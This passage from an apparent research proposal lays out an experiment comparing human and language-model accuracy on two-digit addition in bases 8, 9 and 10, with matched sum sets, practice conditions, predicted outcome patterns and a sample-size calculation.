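|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 + 41 = 64 | 23 + 41 = 64 | 23 + 41 = 64 |
| One | 26 + 34 = 62 | 27 + 34 = 62 | 28 + 34 = 62 |
| Two | 26 + 52 = 100 | 27 + 62 = 100 | 28 + 72 = 100 |

This avoids the filter that gave Wu and colleagues' base-9 sums so many extra carries. The match isn't perfect, because some digits are slightly larger in base 10. If anything, that should make the base-10 sums a little harder, so it can't explain lower accuracy in base 9. With 36 sets of each kind, every person could solve 36 sums in each base without seeing two sums from the same set. The order of the bases would vary from person to person.

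Researchers would recruit 300 adults who say they have never worked in a base other than 10 and randomly assign them to practice 600 sums in base 8, 600 in base 9, or none. They would test models from several families as supplied, then fine-tune one copy of each on the same 600 base-8 sums and another on the same 600 base-9 sums. As a control, they would train small networks from scratch, each on a single base and all with the same number of examples. None of the practice sums would appear in the test.

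People and language models would get the same explanation of each number base, one worked example and a comprehension check. Both groups would then take the test under two conditions. In the quick condition, people would have a few seconds per sum and no paper, and models would give only the answer. In the slow condition, people would have a minute per sum and paper, and models would write out their working. Neither group could use a calculator or run code. People would earn a small bonus for each correct answer.

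Researchers would run a pilot to set the quick time limit so that people get about 90% right in base 10. Newer models may well get every two-digit sum right, so researchers would also build longer sums in the same way and find the length at which each model scores about 90%. This allows one comparison on identical items and another where people and models start from about the same accuracy in base 10.

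The main explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | People without practice | Models as supplied | After practice in base 9 | Networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 is harder in itself | Lower in base 9 than in base 10, even with time | The same | The gap remains | Lower in base 9 |
| People and models both rely on practice with the default | Lower in bases 8 and 9, by similar amounts | Lower in both, but more so in base 9 | The gap shrinks for both | No gap |
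| Mainly models rely on it | Little loss with time and paper | A large loss in base 9, even with working | The gap shrinks for models | No gap |
| The test allows too little room to work | A loss only in the quick condition | A loss only without written working | The gap shrinks in the quick condition | No gap |

Real results would probably mix these patterns, so researchers should record the wrong answers as well. A solver that ignores the rule and adds in base 10 will answer 89 to 27 + 62. It will also correctly answer every sum without carries, because those answers are the same in all three bases.

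The sums without carries can also show whether a solver converts to base 10. A solver that adds 23 and 41 directly in base 9 follows the same steps as in base 10, so it should be just as fast and accurate. A solver that converts has to turn the numbers into 21 and 37, add them to get 58, and turn 58 back into 64. It should be slower or write more, and make more mistakes.

Before collecting data, the researchers would have to decide how small a human loss counts as no loss. Suppose they choose 5 points, and people's true losses have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 unpracticed people scoring around 85% to 90%, the 95% interval for the average loss would extend about 2.5 points in each direction. If the true average loss in base 9 is zero, an interval that narrow would normally rule out a loss of 5 points.
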